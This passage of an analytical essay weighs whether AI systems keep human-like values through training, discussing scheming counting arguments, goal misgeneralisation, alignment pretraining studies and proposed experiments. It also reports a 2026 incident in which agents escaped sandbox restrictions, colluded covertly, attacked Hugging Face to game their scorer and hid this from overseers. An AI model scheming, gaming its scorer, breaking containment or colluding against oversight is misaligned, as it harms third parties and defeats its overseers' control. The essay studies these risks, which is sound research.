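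Drift away from ordinary language would matter because much of the human prior is a prior over text. A model that reasons about a clinical trial in ordinary sentences will often use phrases that, in human writing, precede discussion of consent and safety. If it reasons in a shorthand that no person has used, those associations may be weaker, though the model could still have the concepts.

### Learning from experience and from other models

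David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect AI to depend less and less on human data. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) says their paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for a shift toward systems that learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations. According to Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they see such agents as the path to superhuman intelligence. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* calls the paper "conceptual and forward-looking", so it is evidence of what some researchers intend, not of how learning from experience affects a human prior.

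If experience comes after pretraining, its effect depends on which model the penalty uses as a reference. Suppose developers train at β = 0.1, which left the dangerous plan at 1.5 in 10,000, and then use each trained model as the reference for the next round. Each round multiplies the odds by 148. After three rounds, the dangerous plan is about 3.3 times as likely as the ordinary one, although no single round moved the model very far.

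Plans that always earn the same reward keep their relative odds through any number of rounds. A system could therefore lose human engineering habits, because better methods earn more reward, but keep human manners, because nothing in training rewards changing them. But the formula treats every output separately. In a real network, training on one task can change behavior on others, as when training on insecure code made models malicious in general.

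The human prior can also change before reinforcement learning begins, because models now write some of the text that later models learn from. Deliberate distillation shows how much such text can alter a model. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger system. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, whereas reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Machine-written text can thus introduce patterns that a model wouldn't have found by practising on its own, though in this case the teacher had learned from human text.

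The cumulative effect depends on what text enters the next training set. In the dangerous-plan example, suppose that each generation is tuned at β = 0.1 and that, from the second generation onward, half of the relevant training text is unfiltered output from the previous tuned model.

| Generation | Chance of the dangerous plan in the base model | Chance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First, on human text only | 1 in a million | 1.5 in 10,000 |
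| Second | 0.75 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Third | 0.5% | 45% |

The figures come from an invented example in which every generation rewards the same plan in the same way. They show how an amount of optimisation that is fairly safe with a fixed human prior can become unsafe when its results feed into the next generation's prior.

People also choose which machine-written text to publish and keep, and their choices can restore some of the human prior. If they remove 99% of the dangerous plans before the next training run, the base model's chance of producing one never rises above about two in a million. But if machines write more than about two-thirds of the text, the chance grows with every generation even with this filter.

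## What each prediction implies for an AI system's values

How much of the human prior survives training matters most for a system's values, because training doesn't fully determine them. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge of the level. Going for the coin and going right earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right. When they randomized the coin's position in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin instead.

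In the original game, two goals fitted the training equally well, and the agent's inductive bias determined which one it learned. A research assistant's training might likewise fit both helping people and getting their approval. Moving the coin separated the two goals in the game, but no similar test can separate the assistant's two possible goals in every important situation. In situations that training didn't cover, the assistant's values would depend on something like simplicity if the sampled-plan view is right, and would be roughly what people's would be if the human-prior view is right.

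### Why training corrects beliefs more than goals

Yudkowsky thinks training corrects false beliefs but not goals that go wrong only outside the training cases. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he adds that a system that learns to find things out in one area can use the same methods elsewhere, because there is only one world to be right about. He sees nothing comparable that would carry good goals from one area to another, so he expects a system's abilities to extend further beyond its training than its good behaviour does.

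His precedent is evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for reproductive success. Humans eventually became able to land on the Moon, but they did not come to care about reproductive success for its own sake, and many use contraception.

The coin game partly supports this. The wrong goal survived training when no episode exposed it, but training corrected it when a few episodes did. Yudkowsky worries about cases that developers can't safely include in training, above all the case where a system really could overpower them. He also points out that human raters make systematic errors. If raters give higher scores to flattering answers, the goal of pleasing them fits the scores better than the goal of being honest, so more training makes the problem worse.

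The asymmetry explains why a gap remains, but is little help in predicting what fills it. Evolution had no equivalent of pretraining on billions of pages that describe and discuss the desired behaviour, so it is a weak guide to a system that starts from human text.

### The counting argument for scheming

One answer is that the gap fills with whatever kind of goal is most common. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined this argument for a particular kind of misaligned system. A schemer, in his sense, understands how its developers are training it and performs well in order to gain power later. The argument has four steps:

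1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Good behaviour in training is a useful first step whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
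4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith isn't sure it does, since training might keep changing a schemer's goals however well the schemer behaves. But he mostly accepts the first three steps, and his main objection is to the strict form of the fourth. If you don't know which food Bob prefers, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate. Even with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he might choose Mexican because he likes it better. SGD might similarly favour one class of system over another, regardless of how many members each class has.

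Carlsmith keeps a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer, so without a good reason to think training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system somewhat more able than people, trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks.

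Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can cancel schemers' numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, provided they select against schemers in particular. A large model may go through more than a million steps. But a schemer that scores exactly as well as an honest system survives any number of steps that reward only the score. Carlsmith hopes that schemers score slightly worse, because they have to work out why good behaviour serves their aims and keep checking for a chance to defect.

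### The attack from overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the fourth step in both its strict and hazy forms. It constructs a parallel argument with a false conclusion. The premise is that networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit (memorise their training examples and fail on new ones) can do almost anything outside the training set. The conclusion is that training should produce an overfitting network, because there are more of them.

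Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get only about 5,000 of the other problems right. Real networks do far better, even though they can also represent functions that do badly on new problems. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got near-perfect scores on the training set but less than 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%.

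Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when we know no reason to favour one. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability of a schemer is 50%. If we use the four classes of high-scoring system that Carlsmith discusses, it is 25%. If we list individual goals, it is close to 100%. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) agrees that nobody can apply the principle coherently, but adds that ignorance about a system's goals is still a reason to be uncertain. Belrose and Pope, by contrast, put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

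Carlsmith replied with a fuller version of the restaurant example. Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, Carlsmith would put a hefty probability on Bob choosing Chinese food. If he then learned that Bob played golf last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, he would know that counting gives the wrong answer about Bob's leisure, but that is little evidence about Bob's taste in food. Carlsmith thinks a hefty probability on overfitting would also have been reasonable before anyone had tried training large networks. The finding that they don't overfit bears on scheming only if the same bias in SGD that prevents overfitting also works against schemers.

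A network that overfits fails on new problems, but a schemer would pass them, since it has the same reason to behave well on new tests as on old ones. Good test scores are therefore strong evidence that stochastic gradient descent doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit the training data, but weak evidence about which goal lies behind good behaviour. They do seriously weaken any argument that assigns scheming a high probability just by counting the possible networks that would scheme.

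Belrose and Pope also offer direct evidence about which functions SGD favours. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out long chains of if-then reasoning. This second point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over thousands of tokens. Carlsmith welcomed this kind of evidence and said that, if it holds up, it matters far more than the merits of counting arguments.

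### Counting with weights

The sampled-plan view assumes that a plan's probability falls with its length, not that all plans are equally likely. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued that weighting by simplicity and counting are the same argument. For example, the instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever is in the computer's memory at that point. The shorter instruction doesn't specify the goal, so it covers a huge number of arbitrary goals. The takeover plan became more likely in the same way, by leaving unimportant details unspecified.

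The parody doesn't refute this version, because a bias toward simple functions predicts good generalisation, such as learning addition, and might still favour arbitrary goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once the weights determine the result. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The defenders answered that under every reasonable weighting they could think of, most of the weight still falls on goals people wouldn't want. The critic replied that a similar argument would rule out assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training, but such assistants do exist.

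Much depends on how simplicity affects training, and Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save a system almost no parameters. Suppose a system has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, and training gives it a goal by pointing its motivation at one of them. An efficient code needs on average no more than 50 bits to pick out a concept. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. He estimates that a schemer's extra reasoning would waste a much larger share of its resources.

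But if every extra bit halves a goal's probability, 50 bits are no longer negligible. If all the pointers are 50 bits long, the intended goal has about one chance in a quadrillion before training favours any of them. If training uses the intended concept so often that its pointer shrinks to five bits, the chance is one in 32. So the choice of language matters for goals as it did for plans. Carlsmith doubts the purely abstract version, which might predict that a system trained to collect gold coins will want to maximise hydrogen because hydrogen is simple. If concepts that matter in training become simpler to use as goals, the intended goal becomes more likely, but so does the goal of getting reward.

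Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling them at random, and the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. Developers likewise start from human data and existing models, so Gyges thinks the size of the space of possible minds is irrelevant. The comparison works against the idea of a random draw from all minds. It works less well against Yudkowsky's asymmetry, because evolution selects against a protein that fails, while training doesn't penalize a goal that fails only outside training. Gyges claims only that disaster isn't the default, not that AI is inherently safe.

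Belrose and Pope also object that a system may have no separate goal to count. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits. On their view, a goal is a description of behaviour, not a part inside the system that causes it. Belrose later called this an argument in the alternative, which matters only to people who still accept some form of indifference. Carlsmith answered that some goals plainly do explain behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will help. A system that plans for months in this way would have goals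 in a sense that matters, whatever its internal structure.

### Why simplicity can't recover what people want

Developers might try to avoid the problem by having a system work out human values from human behaviour and then adopt them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to work out those values, even if the system can predict everything a person does.

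They describe a person with two components. A reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes. The resulting policy π is the rule for what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Without further assumptions, any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway.

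Suppose that Maria buys fruit instead of cake whenever she is in a shop, but eats the cake at parties where both are on the table. Here are five explanations that fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | What Maria wants | How she chooses | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fruit | Well in shops, badly at parties | Keep cake out of reach |
| Negated | Cake | Badly in shops, well at parties | Put cake in her shopping |
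| Indifferent planner | Nothing | The same way whatever she wants | Anything |
| Greedy planner | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Change nothing |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid what she does | As badly as possible | Make her buy cake and eat fruit at parties |

The last three are what Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate pairs. The greedy one gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest reward. Given a description of the policy, a programmer could write any of the three in a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description, because combining the planner p and the reward R produces the policy, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. The negated explanation reverses both components of the ordinary one, which leaves the policy unchanged.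 It is about as simple as the ordinary explanation but leads to the opposite advice.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Someone could rig a language to make the ordinary explanation the shortest, as with the rigged languages for plans. The proof doesn't establish that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, because the ordinary explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They note that people disagree about these details between cultures, within a culture, and even with themselves when the questions come in a different order. If the details take 1,000 extra bits, a simplicity weighting makes the ordinary explanation about 2^1,000 times less likely than a degenerate one.

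A critic objected that Maria's actual wants and weaknesses produced her behaviour, so describing them might be the shortest way to describe it. The degenerate explanations would then contain the ordinary one and couldn't be simpler. This is a fair challenge to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the negated explanation. The critic thought that if reversals were a problem here, they would make Occam's razor useless in physics too, since one can also reverse parts of a physical theory so that the changes cancel. The reply was that predicting every event would solve the physicist's problem, but someone who can predict everything Maria does still has to decide whether to hide the cake.

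People still manage to interpret one another, usually in similar ways. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. A system might get these assumptions from a human prior. People often write about regretting the cake, and a model that predicts such writing well can predict that most readers would say Maria wanted fruit. This is a prediction about people's judgements, and training can correct it. The theorem still leaves a gap, because a system that predicts the judgement won't necessarily act on it. But a developer who starts from a language model can at least ask for the human interpretation, while one who starts from simplicity alone has no way to identify it.

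### What a human-like system would inherit

If an AI system inherits human values, it will inherit care for others and a sense of fairness, but also ambition, resentment and a readiness to deceive. Carlsmith opens his report on scheming with the human examples of a politician who claims to care about a voter's pet issue, a job candidate who claims to be thrilled about widgets, and a child who promises never to misbehave again. People regularly behave well while being assessed to get into a position where they can do as they like. Scheming therefore remains possible under the human prior, but its likelihood depends on how often a person in the system's position would scheme rather than on how many goals would motivate scheming.

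Cannell accepted that human-like systems aren't aligned by default, since people aren't aligned by default with one another. His example of AIXI copies with different rewards shows that agents can agree perfectly about facts and still conflict. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a similar position. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like systems probably can too, but they would need good prosocial motivations, and writing code that produces these is an unsolved problem.

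Cannell hoped that developers could steer a system's values by choosing its training data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested a version of this, in which developers train a base model on documents about the values they want before they fine-tune it. In some tests, two motivations fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, and the researchers checked which one the model followed when the two would lead to different actions. The documents did influence which motivation it followed, but small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data undid the effect. The documents also worked less well when they only described a behaviour and the training included no examples of it.

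Even decent human values might not be good enough in a powerful system. Most people's flaws do limited damage because other people can resist, compete with or replace them. A system running in millions of copies would have the same flaws in every copy, and might be too capable for anyone to restrain. But developers can aim for a better character than the average person's. They can train for the patience of a good nurse and test for vindictiveness, though a system that hides its resentment would pass some of those tests.

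### From human-like to acceptable

The chance that a system's values turn out acceptable depends on three probabilities. Let h be the chance that they are human-like, a the chance that human-like values are acceptable, and b the chance that other values are acceptable. Then

P(acceptable) = h · a + (1 − h) · b

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 80%, a is 70% and b is 1%. The total is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.562, or about 56%. Someone fairly confident that AI systems will have human-like values should therefore still expect unacceptable ones almost half the time. Raising each input by ten percentage points while leaving the others alone gives:

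| Input raised | From | To | New total | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values are human-like (h) | 80% | 90% | 63.1% | 6.9 |
| Human-like values are acceptable (a) | 70% | 80% | 64.2% | 8.0 |
| Other values are acceptable (b) | 1% | 11% | 58.2% | 2.0 |

The chance that human-like values are acceptable has the largest effect on the total, though Bensinger and Cannell mostly debated whether systems will be human-like at all. Certainty that systems will be human-like would raise the total only to 70%, while certainty that human-like values are acceptable would raise it to about 80%. This order depends on the starting point, because a change in a matters more than an equal change in h only while h is larger than a − b. At an h of 50%, with the other two inputs unchanged, human likeness would matter more.

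The two sides also disagree about h by much more than ten points. The total would fall to about 8% if h were 10%, or if h stayed at 80% but only 10% of human-like systems were acceptable.

A sampled-plan theorist would be least willing to raise the 1% for other values, but that figure depends on what people want the system to do. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. He agrees with Yudkowsky that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that optimises the long-term future extremely hard. But he thinks developers shouldn't build such a system, because even human-like motives with small flaws could make it dangerous. If half of the systems with other values were acceptable for more limited work, the total in the example would rise from 56% to 66%. For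 a system with unlimited power over the future, a should probably fall along with b.

Nobody knows any of the three inputs well, so the 2023 exchange turned to the burden of proof. The commenter who called human training data a "ray of hope" thought the burden lay firmly on anyone claiming that things would probably be fine. When Pope observed that people with different inductive biases are not terminally opposed to one another, the commenter answered that many would say some people are. Pope, by contrast, wanted the pessimists to state their prior. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no testable theory for its claim that AI systems will have alien preferences.

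Both demands are reasonable, but for different purposes. Someone estimating a probability shouldn't move it toward disaster or safety just because the other side hasn't proved its case, and Pope is right that a confident forecast of doom needs a stated prior. But the commenter is right when someone is deciding whether to give a system power that people couldn't take back, because a mistake might be permanent. In that case, evidence that the system thinks like a person would support only the first of the three inputs.

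## Evidence that would separate the two predictions

An observation helps to decide between two views only if they give it different probabilities. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, where E is the observation,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | human-prior view) / P(E | sampled-plan view)

Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely and then has a friendly conversation with an AI assistant. If such a conversation has a probability of 90% under the human-prior view and 80% under the sampled-plan view, the odds change by a factor of only 1.125, and the probability of the human-prior view rises from 50% to about 53%. An observation with probabilities of 60% and 5% would change the odds by a factor of 12.

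Twenty independent observations, each as weak as one friendly conversation, would together change the odds by a factor of about 10.5. But friendly conversations aren't independent. After a hundred of them, both views predict that the next one will be friendly too, so it barely changes the odds.

Friendly replies are likely under the sampled-plan view too, because companies reward them and a system that produces whatever works will produce them, however it might act when the stakes are high. High benchmark scores also do little to separate the two views. Both views are about very capable systems, and a score usually records whether an answer was right, not how the system found it. A correct proof earns the same mark whether it follows the textbook or takes a route no mathematician would. Comparisons with brain scans are mostly about a model's concepts, not its plans.

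People also need to state their probabilities before they see the result. A view that could explain either of two outcomes equally well gives each about 50%. If a rival view gave the actual outcome 90%, the odds favoring the rival over the first view should rise by a factor of 1.8, however good the first view's explanation sounds afterwards.

### Changing the human data

One way to find out how much human text affects a model's choices is to change the text and keep the later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens. The first model had ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent non-human characters as evil, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two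 had the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, in the sense that it would help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

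| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the stories about bad AI only moved the model from slightly better than guessing to guessing. They had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover. The stories about good AI had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover. Many of them describe an AI system that considers the bad action and rejects it, which may be why they worked better than removing the subject altogether.

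All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on stories about good AI. The gap was 25 percentage points, compared with 36 before post-training, though the two measurements used different instructions. However, the model trained on stories about bad AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other runs, they added the stories about bad AI late in training, and the harm lasted.

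These results count against the view that post-training would erase the influence of human data. They are weaker evidence about Bensinger's claim. Someone who expects AI systems to sample plans can accept that a small model picks the option its training text makes likely, since choosing between two written actions is very different from devising a plan that no person could. Tice and colleagues list other limits. They trained each model only once, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common at the leading companies. Training on the good stories also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

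The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives an idea of how durable the effect might be. Lowering the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% divides their odds by about 8.3. If we treat the average as a single choice, a reward advantage of 0.21 for the bad action would cancel that reduction at β = 0.1, and an advantage of 0.04 would cancel it at β = 0.02. A good next experiment would therefore continue training all four models on long tasks, with a small reward for the bad action in only half of the runs. It would strongly support the human-prior view if the models' differences survived even where bad behaviour was rewarded, and the sampled-plan view if they disappeared even without the reward.

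### Removing the human data

Developers can remove human data entirely when they train game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules, but became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Human data is therefore unnecessary for superhuman planning, at least in games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

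AlphaGo is more informative than AlphaZero about what later training does to a human prior, because AlphaZero never had one. AlphaGo's model of human play assigned a very low probability to its most famous move against Lee Sedol, but self-play and search led AlphaGo to choose it. The move was harmless, and human players came to admire it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied how different AlphaZero's chess knowledge is from that of humans in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted concepts from the network that may go beyond what human players know, and gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts. All four got better at solving such positions.

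Grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts, which gives some support to Cannell's idea that efficient solutions are few. If the concepts had been entirely foreign, studying them shouldn't have helped. But the grandmasters could study only the concepts that researchers managed to extract, and people can learn ideas they would be unlikely to think of themselves. They might likewise understand a ruthless plan for brain emulation once they read it, even though none of them would have proposed it.

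Comparing two chess programs of equal strength, one that started from human games and one that started from random play, would separate the views better. Researchers would count how often each program chooses the move grandmasters prefer. They would use only positions with several equally good moves, because every strong player finds the right move when there is only one. If the program that started from human games kept its human preferences through long self-play, the prior it learned from those games would have survived wherever winning didn't depend on it. If the two programs' choices became indistinguishable, training would have erased that prior.

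Developers can remove some human text from a language model's training data, as Tice and colleagues did, although they could not remove all of it and still ask the model for a plan in English. For example, they could remove everything about informed consent, then give the filtered model and an ordinary one the same reinforcement learning on research tasks. On the human-prior view, the ordinary model will keep asking volunteers for permission, and the filtered model will ask much less often. On the sampled-plan view, both models will eventually ask only when asking helps.

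### Comparing plans directly

Bensinger's claim is about whole plans for hard goals, so the most direct test would be to give people and models the same hard goals and compare their plans as the models receive more reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues mention a simulation that provides part of the evidence needed. Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it conspired with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Both views can explain this, since human executives have done the same things. To tell the views apart, we would need to know how often people with the same instructions collude and lie, and whether the model did so more often as reinforcement learning progressed.

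A full experiment could simulate a research park. Each team would have a budget and a difficult engineering goal, and would share a computing cluster with rival teams and a power supply with local residents. Extra computing and power would have to improve a team's chance of success, and teams would need some way to take them at other people's expense. Otherwise, both views would predict the same behaviour. Some goals should be achievable for a good human team and others too hard for most such teams, because the sampled-plan view predicts the biggest differences on the hardest tasks.

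The experiment would compare teams of human experts with several versions of one model, including one trained only to imitate human demonstrations and others saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The human teams would need a real reward for success and no fear of punishment, because people who might lose their jobs for cheating behave better than their values alone would explain, and the model doesn't face that threat.

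Judges who didn't know which plans came from people would record how much each team or model took beyond what the task needed, what harm it did to residents and rivals, whether it asked permission, and whether it interfered with the people running the test. They should compare human teams with models that have similar success rates. Otherwise, a weak model might seem considerate only because it failed to take anything.

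Each model would also have to predict what a good human team would do. A model might predict that the team would warn residents before cutting off their power, while its own plan cuts the power without warning. Such a model would have human concepts and could predict human habits, but it would not plan as people do. If the predictions and plans remained similar even on the hardest tasks, that would support the human-prior view.

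Suppose that human teams take shared resources without asking in 20% of tasks. The human-prior view predicts about the same rate for a heavily trained model, while the sampled-plan view, let's say, predicts 60%. If the model does it in six out of ten independent tasks, the odds change by

(0.6 / 0.2)^6 × (0.4 / 0.8)^4 ≈ 46

in favour of the sampled-plan view. If it does it in only two of the ten, they change by about 28 to 1 in the other direction. Ten tasks of this kind would be worth more than any number of friendly conversations.

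The reward should be designed so that taking other people's resources raises the score in some training runs and makes no difference in others. The KL formula predicts that human restraint will gradually disappear in the first kind of run but last in the second. If restraint disappeared even where it didn't lower the score, something other than reward would have to be replacing it, perhaps a preference for shorter plans. Training on one task can affect behavior on another, though, so the researchers would have to keep the two kinds of run separate.

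The models might also recognise the research park as a test and behave well only there. Researchers could check for this by removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional", as in the workspace experiments on Claude.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two views without such controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models running under reduced safeguards got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

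METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than steal the answers to their tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. They had already found a general way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method.

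A sampled-plan theorist would explain the attack as a result of training that rewards success. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* compares the agents to the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips, which also pursues the objective it was given. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* presents the attack as a counterexample to the idea that language models only imitate people and will be nice if they play a nice character. It argues that training on long tasks adds goals based on success. The essay assumes that the agents wanted the answer key, but its argument works just as well if they wanted to fool the scorer. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning effort. More search should have that effect if it gradually overcomes a human prior. But the finding also fits human-like biases, since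 a student who spends hours on an impossible exam may start to think about cheating.

There is also evidence for the human-prior view. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pressed each other to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group "in a very human way". Gizmodo likened them to people swept up in a mob. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. None of them alerted OpenAI's researchers. A planner that aimed only to maximise its own score would have no obvious reason to risk failing its task to help other agents, unless it expected something in return.

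In February, Marks and colleagues had predicted that dangerous behaviour in AI systems would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives. Their examples don't include loyalty to a group that is doing wrong, but that trait is familiar too. Hugging Face was attacked whichever reading is correct, so this one is no more comforting than the other.

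Training offers a simpler explanation for much of this. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model as an internal research system trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. Persistence training could account for the relentlessness and collaboration training for the team spirit, whichever view is right about AI in general. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and warns that this may have made the agents seem more coordinated than they were. On the facts known so far, the incident is strong evidence that such systems can be dangerous, but it does little to show which view explains the danger.

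The essayist Rao, in a piece labelled as AI-assisted, calls for experiments in which the competing explanations predict different things. Researchers could rerun the situation in a properly sealed simulation and change one thing at a time:

- They could use a version of the model without the collaboration training. If its agents still made sacrifices for each other, that habit probably came from human text.
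- They could compare versions from different stages of reinforcement learning. A steady rise in attacks would favour the sampled-plan view, especially if a version trained only to imitate people faced the same impossible tasks and gave up.
- They could add an agent that argues against the attack. People often find it easier to refuse once somebody else has. A planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success would ignore the objection unless it affected that chance. Rao describes something similar from OpenAI's account, in which an agent that had recognised the attack as unauthorised went ahead after another agent posted a go-ahead.
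- They could change what the group calls itself. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* points out that people associate the word "swarm" with collective intelligence, but also with stupid or destructive behaviour. If agents who called themselves a research team attacked less often for the same reward, human associations would be affecting their plans.

The comparison across stages of reinforcement learning would be the most useful, because the two views differ most on what happens to human habits as training continues. It would also help to give human security experts the same impossible tasks, with anonymity and a large prize, and see how many cheat.

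### Predictions side by side

The table lists what each view predicts in its plain form. Someone who holds a mixed view would expect results in between.

| Observation | Human-prior view | Sampled-plan view |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | Very likely | Very likely, because training rewards it |
| High benchmark scores | Very likely | Very likely |
| Models that read different stories about AI, after heavy reinforcement learning | Still behave differently | Behave much the same |
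| Equally strong game programs choosing among equally good moves | The one that started from human games prefers more human moves | Both prefer the same moves |
| Resources that successful plans take from others as reinforcement learning increases | About as much as human teams take with the same incentives | More and more, especially on the hardest tasks |
| Steps that protect other people and cost no reward | Remain in the plans | Disappear unless they help |
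| A model's own plan compared with its prediction of a good human team's plan | Similar, even on hard tasks | Further apart as tasks get harder |
| An agent objects to an attack that would help the group | Some of the others hesitate or stop | The others continue unless the objection makes success less likely |
| Agents call themselves a team instead of a swarm | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays about the same |
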